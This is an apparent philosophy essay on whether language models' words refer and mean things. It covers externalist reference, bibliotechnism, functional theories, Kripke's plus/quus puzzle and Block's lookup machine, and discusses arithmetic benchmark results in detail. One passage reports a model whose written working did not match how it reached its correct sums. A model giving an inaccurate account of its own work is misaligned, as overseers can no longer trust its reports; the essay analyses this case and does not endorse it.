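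In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) reply that the connection needn't depend on anything the octopus knows. They imagine Luke, who knows of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano only from reading one sentence, which said that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke texts this to a friend. His message is false, because Kurt Gödel proved it, but it is still about Peano. Luke's only substantive belief about "Peano" fits Gödel, yet his word refers to Peano because he got it from people whose use of it traces back to Peano.

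Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed the externalist view of reference in the 1970s. Putnam observed that many people can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points to an elm and calls it a beech, she is still mistaken, because her word "beech" refers to whatever tree experts call beeches. A model's training text likewise consists of words people have used to talk about things. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that if a chatbot belongs to our speech community, its "Peano" can refer to Peano, however little information it has about him.

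They don't claim to have shown that it belongs. They describe Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen, and who gradually learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would say that Izzy had joined our speech community and could refer to Peano. The case is a persuasive argument against the idea that reference requires seeing or touching things. It is less useful for judging chatbots, because Izzy is human, and we assume he means what he writes for the same reasons we would assume it of anyone.

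The history of a name explains well how Luke can be wrong about nearly everything to do with Peano and still be talking about him. It also keeps the name's reference fixed when a speaker's behaviour varies. If a chatbot says on Monday that the proof is Peano's and on Tuesday that it isn't, both statements are about the same man, so the chatbot has contradicted itself.

### Does borrowing a word take an intention?

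Kripke thought that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same person as the speaker she got it from. If he heard the name "Napoleon" and gave it to his pet aardvark, he wouldn't be talking about the emperor. Hattangadi and Schoubye use this to argue that a history of use isn't enough without an intention to defer to it. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that reference may require an intention, but only a very undemanding one, to use words as one's community does. A child can have that intention without having thought about reference. They leave open whether a language model can.

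Others argue that the intention is unnecessary. As Millière and Buckner report, Koch (2025) argues that a model's design can replace it. Developers build models to reproduce the patterns in human text, so a model will normally use a name as people have used it. Pepp (2025) goes further and argues that mechanical repetition can be enough for anyone to refer to something, citing cases where people do so involuntarily.

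The intention Kripke requires separates continuing an old use of a name from starting a new one. A chatbot usually makes the same distinction in conversation. If a user explains that Napoleon is her aardvark and asks what to feed him, the chatbot suggests termites and doesn't mention the emperor. Either the intention requires so little that a chatbot can have it, or the difference between the two uses is enough to separate them without it. Both answers bring use back into a theory that was supposed to need only history.

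Names shared by many people raise the same difficulty. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Cappelen and Dever proposed that a system's word can refer to the main causal source of the information the system associates with it. Hattangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If the main source were a famous boxer, the proposal would imply that a chatbot telling another Muhammad his credit score was talking about the boxer.

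The natural reply is that the chatbot got this name from the customer's record in its context window, not from old sports reports. That seems right, but it means that we have to trace the history of each occurrence of a name. To tell which history an occurrence belongs to, we would normally look at what the chatbot says next, such as whether it mentions a loan or a title fight. Grindrod cites a proposal by Eliot Michaelson that later events, including how the conversation continues, can settle what a word referred to. Words such as "mammal" have a further problem. Every animal at the start of that word's history was also a vertebrate, so the history alone doesn't explain why the word excludes lizards.

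### Photocopies and new names

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Lederman and Mahowald develop a view they call bibliotechnism, on which language models transmit human meaning, as printing presses do, without having beliefs or intentions. They use cases like that of a page from a biography of Shakespeare that blows into a faulty photocopier. The copies are still about Shakespeare, although nobody intended to make them.

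The obvious problem is that chatbots write sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald address it by considering two simpler programs. The first picks single words at random from a pile of human writing. Each word keeps its meaning because the program copied it from someone who meant it. But if the words happened to form "Shakespeare was born in 1564", Lederman and Mahowald judge that the sentence as a whole would mean nothing, because it was formed by chance. The second program takes a real sentence and swaps one name for another. It might turn the sentence about Shakespeare into "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the sentence's structure.

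Language models preserve what Lederman and Mahowald call intelligibility. A sentence is intelligible in English if someone could understand it according to the conventions of English. Their rough test, which today's models pass, is that models trained on intelligible text should reliably produce intelligible text, and models trained on gibberish should produce gibberish.

Hattangadi and Schoubye object by imagining a community that uses the same strings as English speakers, with the same statistics, but means very different things by them. A model trained on that community's writing would have the same weights and outputs as one trained on English, so they conclude that the model was never sensitive to intelligibility. But a photocopier would fail this test too, and Hattangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies have meaning. Copies of *Silent Spring* would look the same if its words had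 meant something else. An externalist can also accept that the two models are identical and say that their words mean different things because the words came from different communities.

Names that a model makes up are a more serious problem. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT to choose a historical figure, give the person a new name and state some facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, sat on the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. This seems to be Robespierre, yet no one in the training data had called him that. The case is even clearer when a model makes a picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts, because the picture itself is new.

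Perhaps the reference comes from people at some other point. Lederman and Mahowald consider four suggestions:

- Human raters might provide it during post-training, but they expect that models without this training could also do the task well enough.
- Developers might provide it, as the maker of a thermometer gives meaning to a reading that nobody has ever thought about. But one team could build a model for chatting and another could build the same model for measuring the probability of sentences, and it would be odd if only the first team's model could name things.
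- The user might intend the new name to refer to whoever the text describes. But the model would write the same text if a random process had generated the prompt.
- The reader might provide it, which they find the most promising suggestion. But if frogs evolved to croak something like "rain" before wet days, people could learn about the weather from them, and the croak still wouldn't be an English word.

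The third reply depends on a judgement about a very unusual case, which people may not share. A bibliotechnist could also say that the new name gets its reference from old words. If the chatbot writes that it will call the triangle at the top of the picture "Zib", it is using words that already have histories ("triangle", "top" and "picture"), and together they pick out one shape. This helps, but something must also make the chatbot's sentence a real act of naming, since a photocopy of a naming ceremony doesn't name anything. The user's next message might do this. If she writes "make Zib bigger" and the chatbot enlarges the correct triangle, the two of them have a name that works.

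Interpretationists can easily explain the new name by attributing to the chatbot an intention to call the triangle "Zib". Lederman and Mahowald treat the ease of this explanation as some evidence that language models have intentions. Pepp suggests instead that a model could have a more basic ability to keep a particular thing in mind. Either way, history alone doesn't explain the new name, and the interpretationist explanation relies on use.

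New names also complicate Grindrod's view of chatbots, which he takes from Gareth Evans. Evans divided the users of a name into producers, who deal with its bearer directly and can add to what the community knows about it, and consumers, who rely on what producers have passed on. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod argues that language models are only ever consumers but can still use names meaningfully. That seems right for most names, but a chatbot that draws and names a triangle, or an agent that creates and names a folder, can produce information about the thing it has named.

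### What training selects a state to do

Functional theories of representation explain error by what a state is supposed to do. A smoke alarm set off by steam is in error, even if steam sets it off every week, because it was designed to detect smoke. In these theories, evolution or learning takes the place of the designer. A frog's neural state can be about flies and not bees because the state survived by helping ancestral frogs catch flies.

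In Millière and Buckner's summary, a state must carry information about something, and the system must use this information to guide its behaviour. The state must also have the function of doing this, usually because evolution or learning favoured it for that reason. "Use" here means what a state does inside a system, such as making a later layer select a singular verb, whereas in use-based criteria it means what a speaker does with words. Two chatbots could therefore use words identically even though only one had a state with the right effects and history.

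Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models can satisfy such a theory. They distinguish five things that people call "grounding" and say that only one matters here, the connection between a representation and what it refers to. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that this is the kind that matters but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

What people write about bats depends partly on what bats are like, so a model can pick up information about bats from text, just as most of us learned about quarks and ancient cities from books. Selection is harder to find, because pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next word, which seems to be a task about language and not about animals. But in post-training, developers also reward factual accuracy. A state that helps a model correctly say which animals are mammals is then likely to survive, and the correct answers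 depend on the animals. If the same state later leads the model to call a penguin a mammal, the state has misrepresented the penguin.

Researchers can look for misrepresentation inside a model. In an example from Millière and Buckner, a model wrongly follows a singular subject with a plural verb. A probe, which is a small program trained to read information from a model's internal states, may show that the model has encoded the subject as plural. If researchers change that state to singular and the model then produces the correct verb, they have evidence that a misrepresentation caused the error. Behaviour alone couldn't show this, since the wrong verb might have had another cause. But the test relies on a standard of correctness that a theory of function must first supply.

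Post-training may not supply a single standard either. Human raters reward answers they think are true. If they are nearly always right, states that track the truth and states that track what raters believe will earn almost the same rewards, and the history of selection won't determine which of these a model's state has the function of tracking. This is the same problem as the frog's, with "true or widely believed" in place of "fly or bee". Developers can reduce it by having software check answers to mathematics and programming problems, so that the reward doesn't depend on opinion. There may be no such check for a question about history or zoology.

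Grindrod objects instead that models such as GPT-3 were already impressive before any fine-tuning, and that it would be odd if a relatively marginal procedure made the difference between meaning something and meaning nothing. He wrote this in 2024, and in a 2026 blog post Coelho Mollo and Millière say that fine-tuning has since become much more central to what models can do. The size of the procedure also seems to be the wrong measure. Biologists often suggest that feathers first kept animals warm and that selection later favoured them for flight, and this later selection can still give a wing feather its present function.

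Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that pretraining can be enough in narrow domains. A model that learns only to predict legal moves in a board game may develop states that track the pieces, because tracking them helps it predict. On their account, adding a camera or a robot body isn't enough. If developers connect a language model to a robot merely to translate instructions into movements, the robot's movement doesn't give the model's states new content. Coelho Mollo and Millière are more interested in recent robots whose training combines seeing, acting and succeeding, because that training favours states that help produce a result in the world.

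Grindrod thinks these are the wrong theories to apply to a chatbot's sentences, because they explain what makes a mental state mean something. A word already belongs to a language, so a speaker needs much less to use it meaningfully than a mental state needs to have meaning. He prefers Ruth Millikan's account, on which a word survives because speakers and hearers both benefit from it. The function of an ordinary statement is to give the hearer a true belief, and a false statement still has that function. A new occurrence of a word has the word's function if it occurs partly because people have used the word for that function in the past.

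On this account an ant's trail means nothing, because the usefulness of English words had no part in producing it. Grindrod thinks that a chatbot's words qualify, since pretraining makes a model sensitive to why people used each word where they did. He says the words of a bigram model don't qualify, because a model that chooses each word using only the one before picks up too little about why people used the words they did. But this is a difference of degree, and Grindrod doesn't say how much a model has to pick up. He also leaves open how a chatbot's "bat" gets one of its two meanings if no intention selects it.

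A chatbot's sentence and the state behind it could therefore have different contents. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that models represent the world in ways that don't match human concepts. Suppose the state that leads a chatbot to write "mammal" tracks some mixture of having fur and living on land. If the chatbot wrote "Bats are mammals", that would still be a true English sentence about mammals, but we would be wrong to say the chatbot believes bats are mammals. We might find this out by asking about dolphins, which have no fur and live in water.

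## Whether finite behaviour shows which rule a model follows

A wrong answer about dolphins could show that a chatbot's state doesn't track mammals, but a right answer leaves open whether the state tracks all mammals or all except some rare shrew that nobody has asked about. We could ask about the shrew, but then there would be another exception to rule out. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke argued that this problem affects everything people say, and that asking more questions can't solve it.

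### Plus and quus

Suppose Jones has never added a number as large as 57. (For everyone there is some number like this, because nobody has done more than finitely many sums.) She now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic tells her that if she wants to use "+" as she always has, she should answer 5, because what she has always meant by "+" is quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

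x quus y = 5, otherwise.

All of Jones's past sums fit quus as well as they fit plus. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that the sceptic agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125 and grants Jones a perfect memory of her past. He asks only what made it true that she meant plus.

Jones could say that she learned to add by counting. To add x and y, she makes a pile of x marbles and a pile of y marbles, pushes them together and counts the result. The sceptic replies that by "count" she may have meant quount, which agrees with counting for every pile she has dealt with so far. If she explains "count" using another rule, he can reinterpret that rule too.

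Specially constructed alternatives like quus, which philosophers call gerrymandered, also exist outside arithmetic. Reiland (2024), in *Rule-Following II*, quotes Kripke's example of a tabair, which is a table that is not at the base of the Eiffel Tower, or a chair that is. If Jones has never been to the Eiffel Tower, all her uses of "table" so far fit tabairs as well as tables.

More evidence would not settle which rule Jones follows. Kripke's sceptic allows her to know everything about her own behaviour and mind, and says that even then she could find nothing that makes plus the right interpretation. The sceptic concludes that nobody means anything by any word. Kripke called this conclusion "insane and intolerable", and most of the debate since has been about how to avoid it.

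### Three objections to dispositions

The obvious reply to the sceptic is that Jones would have said 125 if someone had asked her earlier, so she was disposed to add rather than quadd. Most use-based criteria depend on a reply like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the philosopher Paul Boghossian counts conceptual role theories among the sceptic's targets for this reason. Kripke raises three objections to the reply.

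One problem is that Jones's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, and she has no disposition to add those. The sceptic can therefore redefine quus so that it gives 5 only for numbers too long for her to read. Every answer she would ever give fits both this function and addition.

A speaker's dispositions also include mistakes. Suppose Smith always forgets to carry, and says that 19 + 19 is 28. We want to say that he is adding badly, but if he means whatever function he is disposed to compute, then he means addition without carrying, and he is doing it perfectly.

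Kripke's last objection is that dispositions concern what Jones will say, whereas meaning concerns what she ought to say. In his words, "the relation of meaning and intention to future action is normative, not descriptive". Brandom rejected regularism on similar grounds. Kripke thought almost all the objections to dispositional theories came down to this one, but philosophers still disagree about whether meaning is normative in any sense that such a theory can't accommodate. In *Semantic Dispositionalism and the Rule-Following Paradox*, Lane suggests an easy answer, that anyone who wants to be understood has a practical reason to use words consistently.

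Reiland argues that the objection applies to words but not to thoughts. We usually speak intentionally, so what we mean should be able to guide us. But mentally classifying something as a table can't be an intentional action, because intentions already involve mental representation. If he is right, the objection is relevant to whether a chatbot means plus by "+", but not to whether some state inside it represents addition.

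### What the replies cost

Kripke argues that we have no idea whether Jones would give the sum of any two numbers if she lived long enough and had enough memory. With a hugely enlarged brain, she might go mad or start to quadd. We could stipulate that she successfully carries out her intentions for "+", but what she intends by "+" is what we were trying to explain.

Simon Blackburn compares Jones to a glass, which is fragile enough to break on Alpha Centauri even though it would decay long before it got there. Boghossian replies that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri without changing, whereas Jones would need a brain the size of the universe. A brain like that would also let her beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody thinks this makes her a potential world champion.

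In his 2020 version, Jared Warren counts only the answers that Jones would give in the great majority of normal situations, when nothing such as drink or exhaustion interferes with her thinking, and that she would give again on rechecking. For sums that are too long for her, he combines simpler dispositions, so he does not need to imagine her with an enlarged brain. For example, her dispositions to add single digits and to carry might together determine an answer that she could never reach herself.

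This deals well with occasional slips, but Smith is sober and would get 28 again if he checked, so Warren seems to have to say that Smith means something other than addition. Critics have also attacked the idea of normal situations. Alexander Miller and Olivia Sultanescu argue that these must be situations in which Jones doesn't mean any of the infinitely many functions like quus, and that it is hard to guarantee this without saying that she means plus. Reiland reports a further objection from Guardo, who asks why the dispositions that remain after we remove the mistakes should determine meaning when the full set doesn't. Berg (2025), in *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, adds cases that he thinks Warren's conditions handle badly.

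David Lewis, in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), argues that which rule Jones follows depends partly on facts that aren't about Jones. Some properties are more natural than others, meaning roughly that they mark real similarities between things. When two interpretations fit what a person does and would do equally well, Lewis holds that the one with the more natural content is correct. Adding is more natural than quadding, which he calls "worse by a disjunction" because it follows one rule for small numbers and another for large ones. Lewis allows that someone could decide to quadd, but she would have to make a special effort to do it.

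Lewis's proposal suits a use-based criterion because naturalness isn't a fact about a speaker's intentions, history or inner workings. Two systems with the same dispositions would still get the same treatment. But the proposal requires a commitment to objective naturalness, and Boghossian sees no obvious notion of naturalness that covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. It is also unclear how Jones knows what she means, since she doesn't work it out by comparing how natural different functions are.

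In his own answer, which he attributed to Wittgenstein, Kripke gives up the search for a fact about which rule a speaker follows. We are entitled to say that Jones means addition if her answers agree with ours often enough, especially in simple cases, and if her mistakes aren't bizarre, so that she still seems to be following our procedure when she gets a sum wrong. This describes how teachers treat pupils, and it explains why the practice is useful, since a grocer and a customer who agree about "five" can do business.

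But other people's dispositions are finite too. Blackburn points out that everything a whole community would ever say fits both addition and a function that gives 5 when the numbers are too long for anyone to add. Wright (1984) likewise concludes that a community is no better placed than a person with a private language to establish objective meaning. So this answer explains when people will accept that a speaker means plus, but it doesn't supply the fact that the sceptic said was missing.

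### A model's dispositions as a table

Warren describes a speaker's dispositions as a table in which the entry for row 68 and column 57 is the answer that she would stably give to 68 + 57. For a person, nobody could ever fill in such a table. A language model with fixed weights and a limited context window really does have something like it. If the vocabulary contains V tokens and the window holds L of them, the number of different texts the model can receive is

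V + V² + … + V^L.

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context window of 128,000 tokens can take about 10^640,000 different texts as input. A table of its behaviour would have one row of next-token probabilities for each text. The table would be finite but far too large to write down. We can still look up any row by running the model.

Being able to rerun a model removes some of the difficulty about dispositions. We can't go back and ask Jones what she would have said yesterday. With a model, we can load the same weights, give it the same text and read off the probabilities, without fatigue or memory of the last attempt affecting the result. If it quadded above 57, we could find out in a few seconds. For any sum that fits in its context window, we don't have to imagine an enlarged brain.

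Models may also avoid a problem that Lane raises for people. A dispositional theory assumes that Jones uses the same sign, "+", on different occasions. Lane thinks that treating two noises or marks as the same sign already involves following a rule, so the theory assumes part of what it should explain. A chatbot's software converts "+" to the same number each time, by a method that an engineer wrote down. A sceptic could still ask what makes two electrical states in the computer the same number, but that question applies to all of engineering.

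The table still doesn't determine which function "+" stands for. Addition is defined for infinitely many pairs of numbers, and only finitely many fit in the window. Consider a function that gives the sum whenever the two numbers and the answer fit, and gives 5 otherwise. A model with a perfect table for addition would also have a perfect table for this function. If we gave the model a longer window, its behaviour there would depend on how engineers extended it, and different methods could give different results. Kripke makes the same point about an enlarged brain, but with a model we can carry out the experiment and get several answers.

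The same argument applies to Jones, whose dispositions are finite too. If it shows that a model doesn't mean plus, it shows that Jones doesn't either. So the finitude objection alone can't show that people mean plus and models don't. It is a reason to think that anyone who relies on a use-based criterion must either add something like Lewis's naturalness or accept that some questions about meaning have no answer. The lack of an answer makes little practical difference when the two functions differ only for numbers that the system will never encounter.

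Mistakes among the answers a model has already given are a more practical problem. Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, report that at the time of writing, Google's calculator gave 0 for 999,999,999,999,999 minus 999,999,999,999,998. We can easily call this an error because the calculator's programmers meant it to subtract. Nobody wrote the rule for addition into a language model in the same way. If a model gets some sums wrong, we can say that it means plus and makes mistakes, or that it means a strange function that matches all its answers, including the wrong ones.

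Lewis gives a reason to prefer plus, since a function with an exception for each wrong answer would be extremely unnatural. But he also says that naturalness has to be weighed against how well an interpretation fits the behaviour, and he doesn't say how much weight each should get. A model that gets one long sum in a thousand wrong plausibly means plus, but it is less clear whether a model that gets most of them wrong does.

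### What models did with longer numbers

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, argue that models are in this second situation. They take Kripke to show that success on a finite set of examples, even unfamiliar ones, can't establish that a model has learned a rule. They therefore propose testing for abstraction (replacing particular numbers with variables) and recursion (applying a procedure repeatedly to its own results), two abilities that they think rules depend on. They used ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and SmolLM2 families. The models had between 135 million and 70 billion weights.

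To test abstraction, they used 214 pairs of word problems. In one pair, Janet has 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The partner problem is about a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 and 53 for different purposes, and sells the rest for $17 each. The model first had to write a formula for Janet's income, given a letter for each quantity:

f(a, b, c, d) = (a − b − c)d.

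Barman and colleagues then gave the model its own formula and the laboratory's numbers, and asked it to calculate (347 − 89 − 53) × 17, which is 3,485. Separately, they asked it to solve the laboratory problem directly.

Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-8B scored almost equally on the direct problems (91.6% and 90.2%), but Qwen3-32B did better when the models used their own formulas (86.9% against 72.0%). When Barman and colleagues rewrote the problems so that the largest number had 13 digits, these formula scores fell to 43.5% and 30.4%. Llama-3.1-70B's formula score fell from 59.3% to 2.3%, and OLMo-2-32B got none right.

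The models were still as good at finding formulas, since the problems about Janet and the others hadn't changed. Qwen3-32B wrote 191 correct formulas in both conditions. It answered 181 of those problems correctly with the ordinary numbers but only 90 with the large ones. In a control condition, the model was given the large numbers already matched to their letters and had to solve each problem without first writing a formula. It scored 45.3%, about the same as with its formulas. The difficulty therefore seems to be in calculating with 13-digit numbers, not in connecting a general formula with a particular case.

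A simpler test used 190 addition and subtraction problems. Qwen3-8B gave the right number for 90% of them but the expected formula for only 65%. The gap is partly due to the marking, which counted equivalent formulas as wrong. After seeing five examples, some of the smallest models did better with formulas than with numbers.

In another experiment, Barman and colleagues gave the models 500 yes-or-no questions in geometry, such as whether three points lie on a line, along with the rule for answering them. The answer was "yes" for half of the questions, so guessing would have scored about 50%. OLMo-2-32B answered 57.4% correctly but showed sound working for only 17.6% of the questions. Qwen3-32B scored 62.0%, and nearly all its correct answers came with sound working. A model's working can be much better evidence that it used a rule than a correct yes or no, which is weak evidence.

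For recursion, the models had to add two numbers by a procedure with four registers: the two numbers, the carry, and the part of the answer found so far. At each step, the procedure adds the last digits and the carry, puts the new digit at the front of the answer and removes the last digits of both numbers. For 95 + 17, the registers should go through these states:

(95, 17, 0, "") → (9, 1, 1, "2") → (0, 0, 1, "12") → 112.

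Barman and colleagues had each model write out every state and then give the sum, with 100 problems for each number length. Qwen3-32B got 90% of the sums right with 5-digit numbers and 39% with 35-digit numbers. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82% to 0%, and the smaller models scored below 5% by 25 digits.

Barman and colleagues say that only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct 5-digit sums came with a correct series of states. In their appendix, they say they found no correct execution even with lenient marking. The two statements conflict, but both imply that the model usually got its correct answers without following the procedure. When adding 55,900 and 40,560, for example, it removed the digits correctly but wrote 0 as every digit of the answer. Its last state would have given 100,000, but it then gave the correct sum, 96,460.

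Across all lengths up to 50 digits, Qwen3-32B removed digits correctly more than 99.9% of the time, but it got the carry right only 49.4% of the time, about what it would have scored by always writing the same digit. Only 28 of its 594 correct sums matched the result of its own last state. Asking for the procedure still seems to have helped. With 35-digit numbers, the model scored 39% when asked for the procedure, 26% when it gave only the sum, and 14% when it worked step by step in its own way.

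Barman and colleagues also trained several models on addition and tested them on longer numbers. Lucie-7B, trained on numbers of up to 30 digits, got 98.6% of sums right within that range. With one or two extra digits it got 13.6% right, and with three or four extra it got 2.3%. They cite several earlier reports that models' arithmetic breaks down as numbers get longer, including a 2025 paper by Yan and colleagues that tests whether language models understand addition by having them add two integers.

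### Mistakes in adding, or another rule?

Barman and colleagues conclude that models haven't really mastered abstraction and recursion. Kripke's argument can't support this conclusion, because their tests are finite too. A model that writes (a − b − c)d might mean by "−" something like quinus, which matches subtraction in the cases tested but differs in others. If Kripke's sceptic is right, no test could show that a model follows a rule, and if he is wrong, ordinary tests may be good evidence. So we should judge the results by the standards we apply to a pupil's homework.

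Teachers distinguish between a pupil who doesn't know how to add and one who knows how but loses her place. Philosophers and linguists call the second pupil's mistake a performance error. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says, someone who forgets to carry a digit in a long sum may still mean addition by "+". Few people could add two 35-digit numbers in their heads, and many would make mistakes on paper, but we don't conclude that they mean something other than addition.

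Performance errors should become more common gradually as the work gets longer. Barman and colleagues accept this, and say that a system that follows a rule should show at worst a "graceful degradation" caused by limits such as memory. We can check this roughly for their own results. Suppose that a model has the same chance p of getting each column right. Then its chance of getting a whole n-digit sum right is

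P(n) = pⁿ.

Qwen3-32B's 90% with 5 digits implies that p is about 0.979, since 0.979⁵ ≈ 0.90. With 35 digits, we should then expect 0.979³⁵, or about 48%. It scored 39%, and with only 100 problems of each length, the difference could easily be due to chance. Its decline is therefore close to what we would expect from a system that adds but makes a mistake in about one column in fifty. For Llama-3.1-70B, the same calculation gives 25% with 35 digits, but it got none right. Its failure needs another explanation, which could still be a limit that gets worse with length, as a person's concentration does.

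Lucie-7B's sudden drop from 98.6% to 13.6% looks much more like quus than a series of slips, with the departure from addition coming just after the longest numbers in training. But a model may also fail with longer numbers because it can't line up their digits. Barman and colleagues tested labelling each digit with its column, which gives a model no information about how to carry. Without the labels, a small Qwen model trained on numbers of up to 20 digits got no sums right with 21 or 22 digits. With the labels, it got 73% of those sums right, and 34% with 23 or 24 digits. So lining up the digits was a large part of the problem, though apparently not all of it. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't fully separate a model's ability to represent long numbers from its ability to add them.

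Qwen3-32B's strange working shows only that the model didn't carry out the procedure it was given. Many procedures compute the same function, and someone who adds from left to right or uses an abacus still means plus by "+". A pupil who does a sum in her head and then invents the working can still add, even though she has disobeyed her teacher. But on Kripke's account of how we judge each other, mistakes should look like mistakes in a procedure we recognise. Qwen3-32B's answers pass that test better than its working does, since a person who wrote a row of zeros and then the correct total would puzzle us.

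Barman and colleagues also restricted the models they tested. They turned off the mode in which Qwen3 models reason at length before they answer, limited how much each model could write, and provided no calculator or other software. Warren would ask whether these conditions are normal for a chatbot or more like testing Jones when she is exhausted. There may be no independent answer, because developers and users decide how a chatbot runs. None of the models was a leading system in October 2026. The results show how these models add under these restrictions, but don't support the general claim that language models lack the rule.

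A better way to tell a slip from a different rule is to ask the model to check its work. If it replaces the wrong answer with the sum, the correct answer is the stable one in Warren's sense. If it gives the same wrong answer again, as Smith would, that is evidence for another rule. The pattern of mistakes also helps. Wrong digits scattered across a long sum suggest slips, whereas someone who meant quus would answer 5 every time.

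We can also test a chatbot by giving it a calculator. Someone who meant quus would think the calculator was broken when it gave 125 for 68 + 57, whereas someone who meant plus but couldn't manage a 35-digit sum would accept the calculator's answer to it. A chatbot that passes long sums to a calculator and relies on the results is behaving like the second person. To check that it doesn't trust just any calculator, we could rig one to give 5 for 68 + 57 and see whether the chatbot objects.

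### General laws and checked proofs

Doing sums is only a small part of how people use "+". They also use it in algebra, where they accept laws such as (x + y) + z = x + (y + z) for all numbers. Quus breaks this law:

(50 quus 10) quus 1 = 60 quus 1 = 5

50 quus (10 quus 1) = 50 quus 11 = 61.

A model that accepts the law and uses it to simplify expressions containing any numbers is therefore not treating "+" as quus. Because the law is general, it alone rules out quus even for numbers that nobody will ever ask the model to add. For a conceptual role theorist, this matters more than whether the model can add 35-digit numbers without error.

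The sceptic can again reply that by "all numbers" the model might mean all numbers below some limit, just as Jones might have meant quount by "count". Kripke considers whether mathematical laws could settle what she meant, and concludes that they can't. But the sceptic now has to give a deviant meaning to "all" as well as to "+", and then to any word that the model uses to explain "all". Each change adds another disjunction to the sceptic's interpretation, which on Lewis's view makes it steadily worse compared with one on which the model just means plus.

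By autumn 2026, frontier systems had shown that they could use general rules in long and unfamiliar arguments. In September, as Live Science reported, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof about the equations of fluid flow, which about 10,000 AI agents had found. The checking program applies fixed definitions and rules to each step of a proof and rejects any step that doesn't follow. These systems couldn't have produced such a proof by repeating familiar patterns of words regardless of what followed from what. That is strong evidence against the claim that no language model can apply a rule beyond the cases it has seen, though these systems were far more capable than those Barman and colleagues tested.

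Tanswell and Berg argued in December 2025 that even extremely reliable models might not share our mathematical concepts. They adapt Kripke's argument into one about knowledge. In their view, we can't be confident that a model has settled on the same concepts as human mathematicians, so its proofs can't give us properly mathematical justification. They don't think having a computer check the proofs solves this. One can agree with part of their argument, because a checked proof is correct whatever the system that wrote it meant, even if it meant nothing. The proof is therefore only indirect evidence of what the system means.

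But Kripke's sceptic can raise the same doubt about any human mathematician. To show that models are worse off, Tanswell and Berg need a relevant difference between models and people, and correction is an obvious candidate. Barman and colleagues suggest one version, in which other people hold a speaker to a rule over time, whereas a model in a test is checked only against a fixed list of answers. That is true of a benchmark, but a model that works with a proof checker gets a new correction whenever it makes a bad step. If it used "+" to mean quus, the checker would reject its proof the first time the difference mattered.

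## Whether it matters how the behaviour is produced

Use-based criteria apply to a system's outputs and dispositions regardless of what produces them, just as a proof checker accepts or rejects each step regardless of how a model came up with it. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argued against this approach by imagining a machine that has all the right dispositions but does hardly any internal processing.

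### The lookup machine

Suppose a large team of programmers lists every series of sentences that two people could type to each other in an hour. The list is finite, because English has finitely many words and people can only type so fast. The programmers keep the conversations in which every second sentence is a sensible reply to what came before, perhaps by deciding what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and store them in a machine. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the user's next sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, picks one and prints its fourth, and so on.

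This machine would reply sensibly to anything anyone typed, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it prints a clever pun, a programmer thought of the pun. Block compares the machine to a man who plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in his game against the other.

Block used the machine to attack a theory of intelligence, meaning the possession of thought or reason, but it raises the same problem for theories of belief. When the machine prints "Bats are mammals", the sentence may well mean that bats are mammals, since a programmer wrote it and meant it, but few people would say that the machine believes it.

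Chatbots aren't lookup machines. Millière and Buckner point out that language models memorise some of their training text word for word, but their capacity to memorise is limited and they also write text that appears nowhere in the training data. However, every chatbot could have a lookup twin, a simple program that finds the current text in a complete table of the chatbot's next-token probabilities and picks a token accordingly. The twin would have exactly the same dispositions as the chatbot, so under a criterion based purely on use, if the chatbot believes something, the twin would believe it too.

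### Replies to Block

One reply is that nobody could build the machine. The psychologist George Miller estimated that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. Block supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100, which gives

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that a theory of what intelligence consists in has to be right about merely possible machines too. This works against someone who thinks that believing something just is having certain dispositions. It doesn't work against someone who only uses behaviour as evidence. No real system could get through a long and varied conversation by looking up its replies, so one that does get through must be doing something else.

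The machine might also fail a harder test, because its replies don't depend on what is happening in the room and it has nothing to print once the hour is up. Block responds that the programmers could store a robot's reactions to every possible series of sights and sounds, since an intelligent being could have senses that distinguish only finitely many of them. No person could pass a test that lasted five hundred years either. We might say that a person with unlimited memory could go on for ever, but then we have to distinguish her memory from whatever processes language, and we are no longer talking only about behaviour. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, holds that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour and not its inner processes. That would rescue the use theorist only if a person would do something that the programmers couldn't add to their list.

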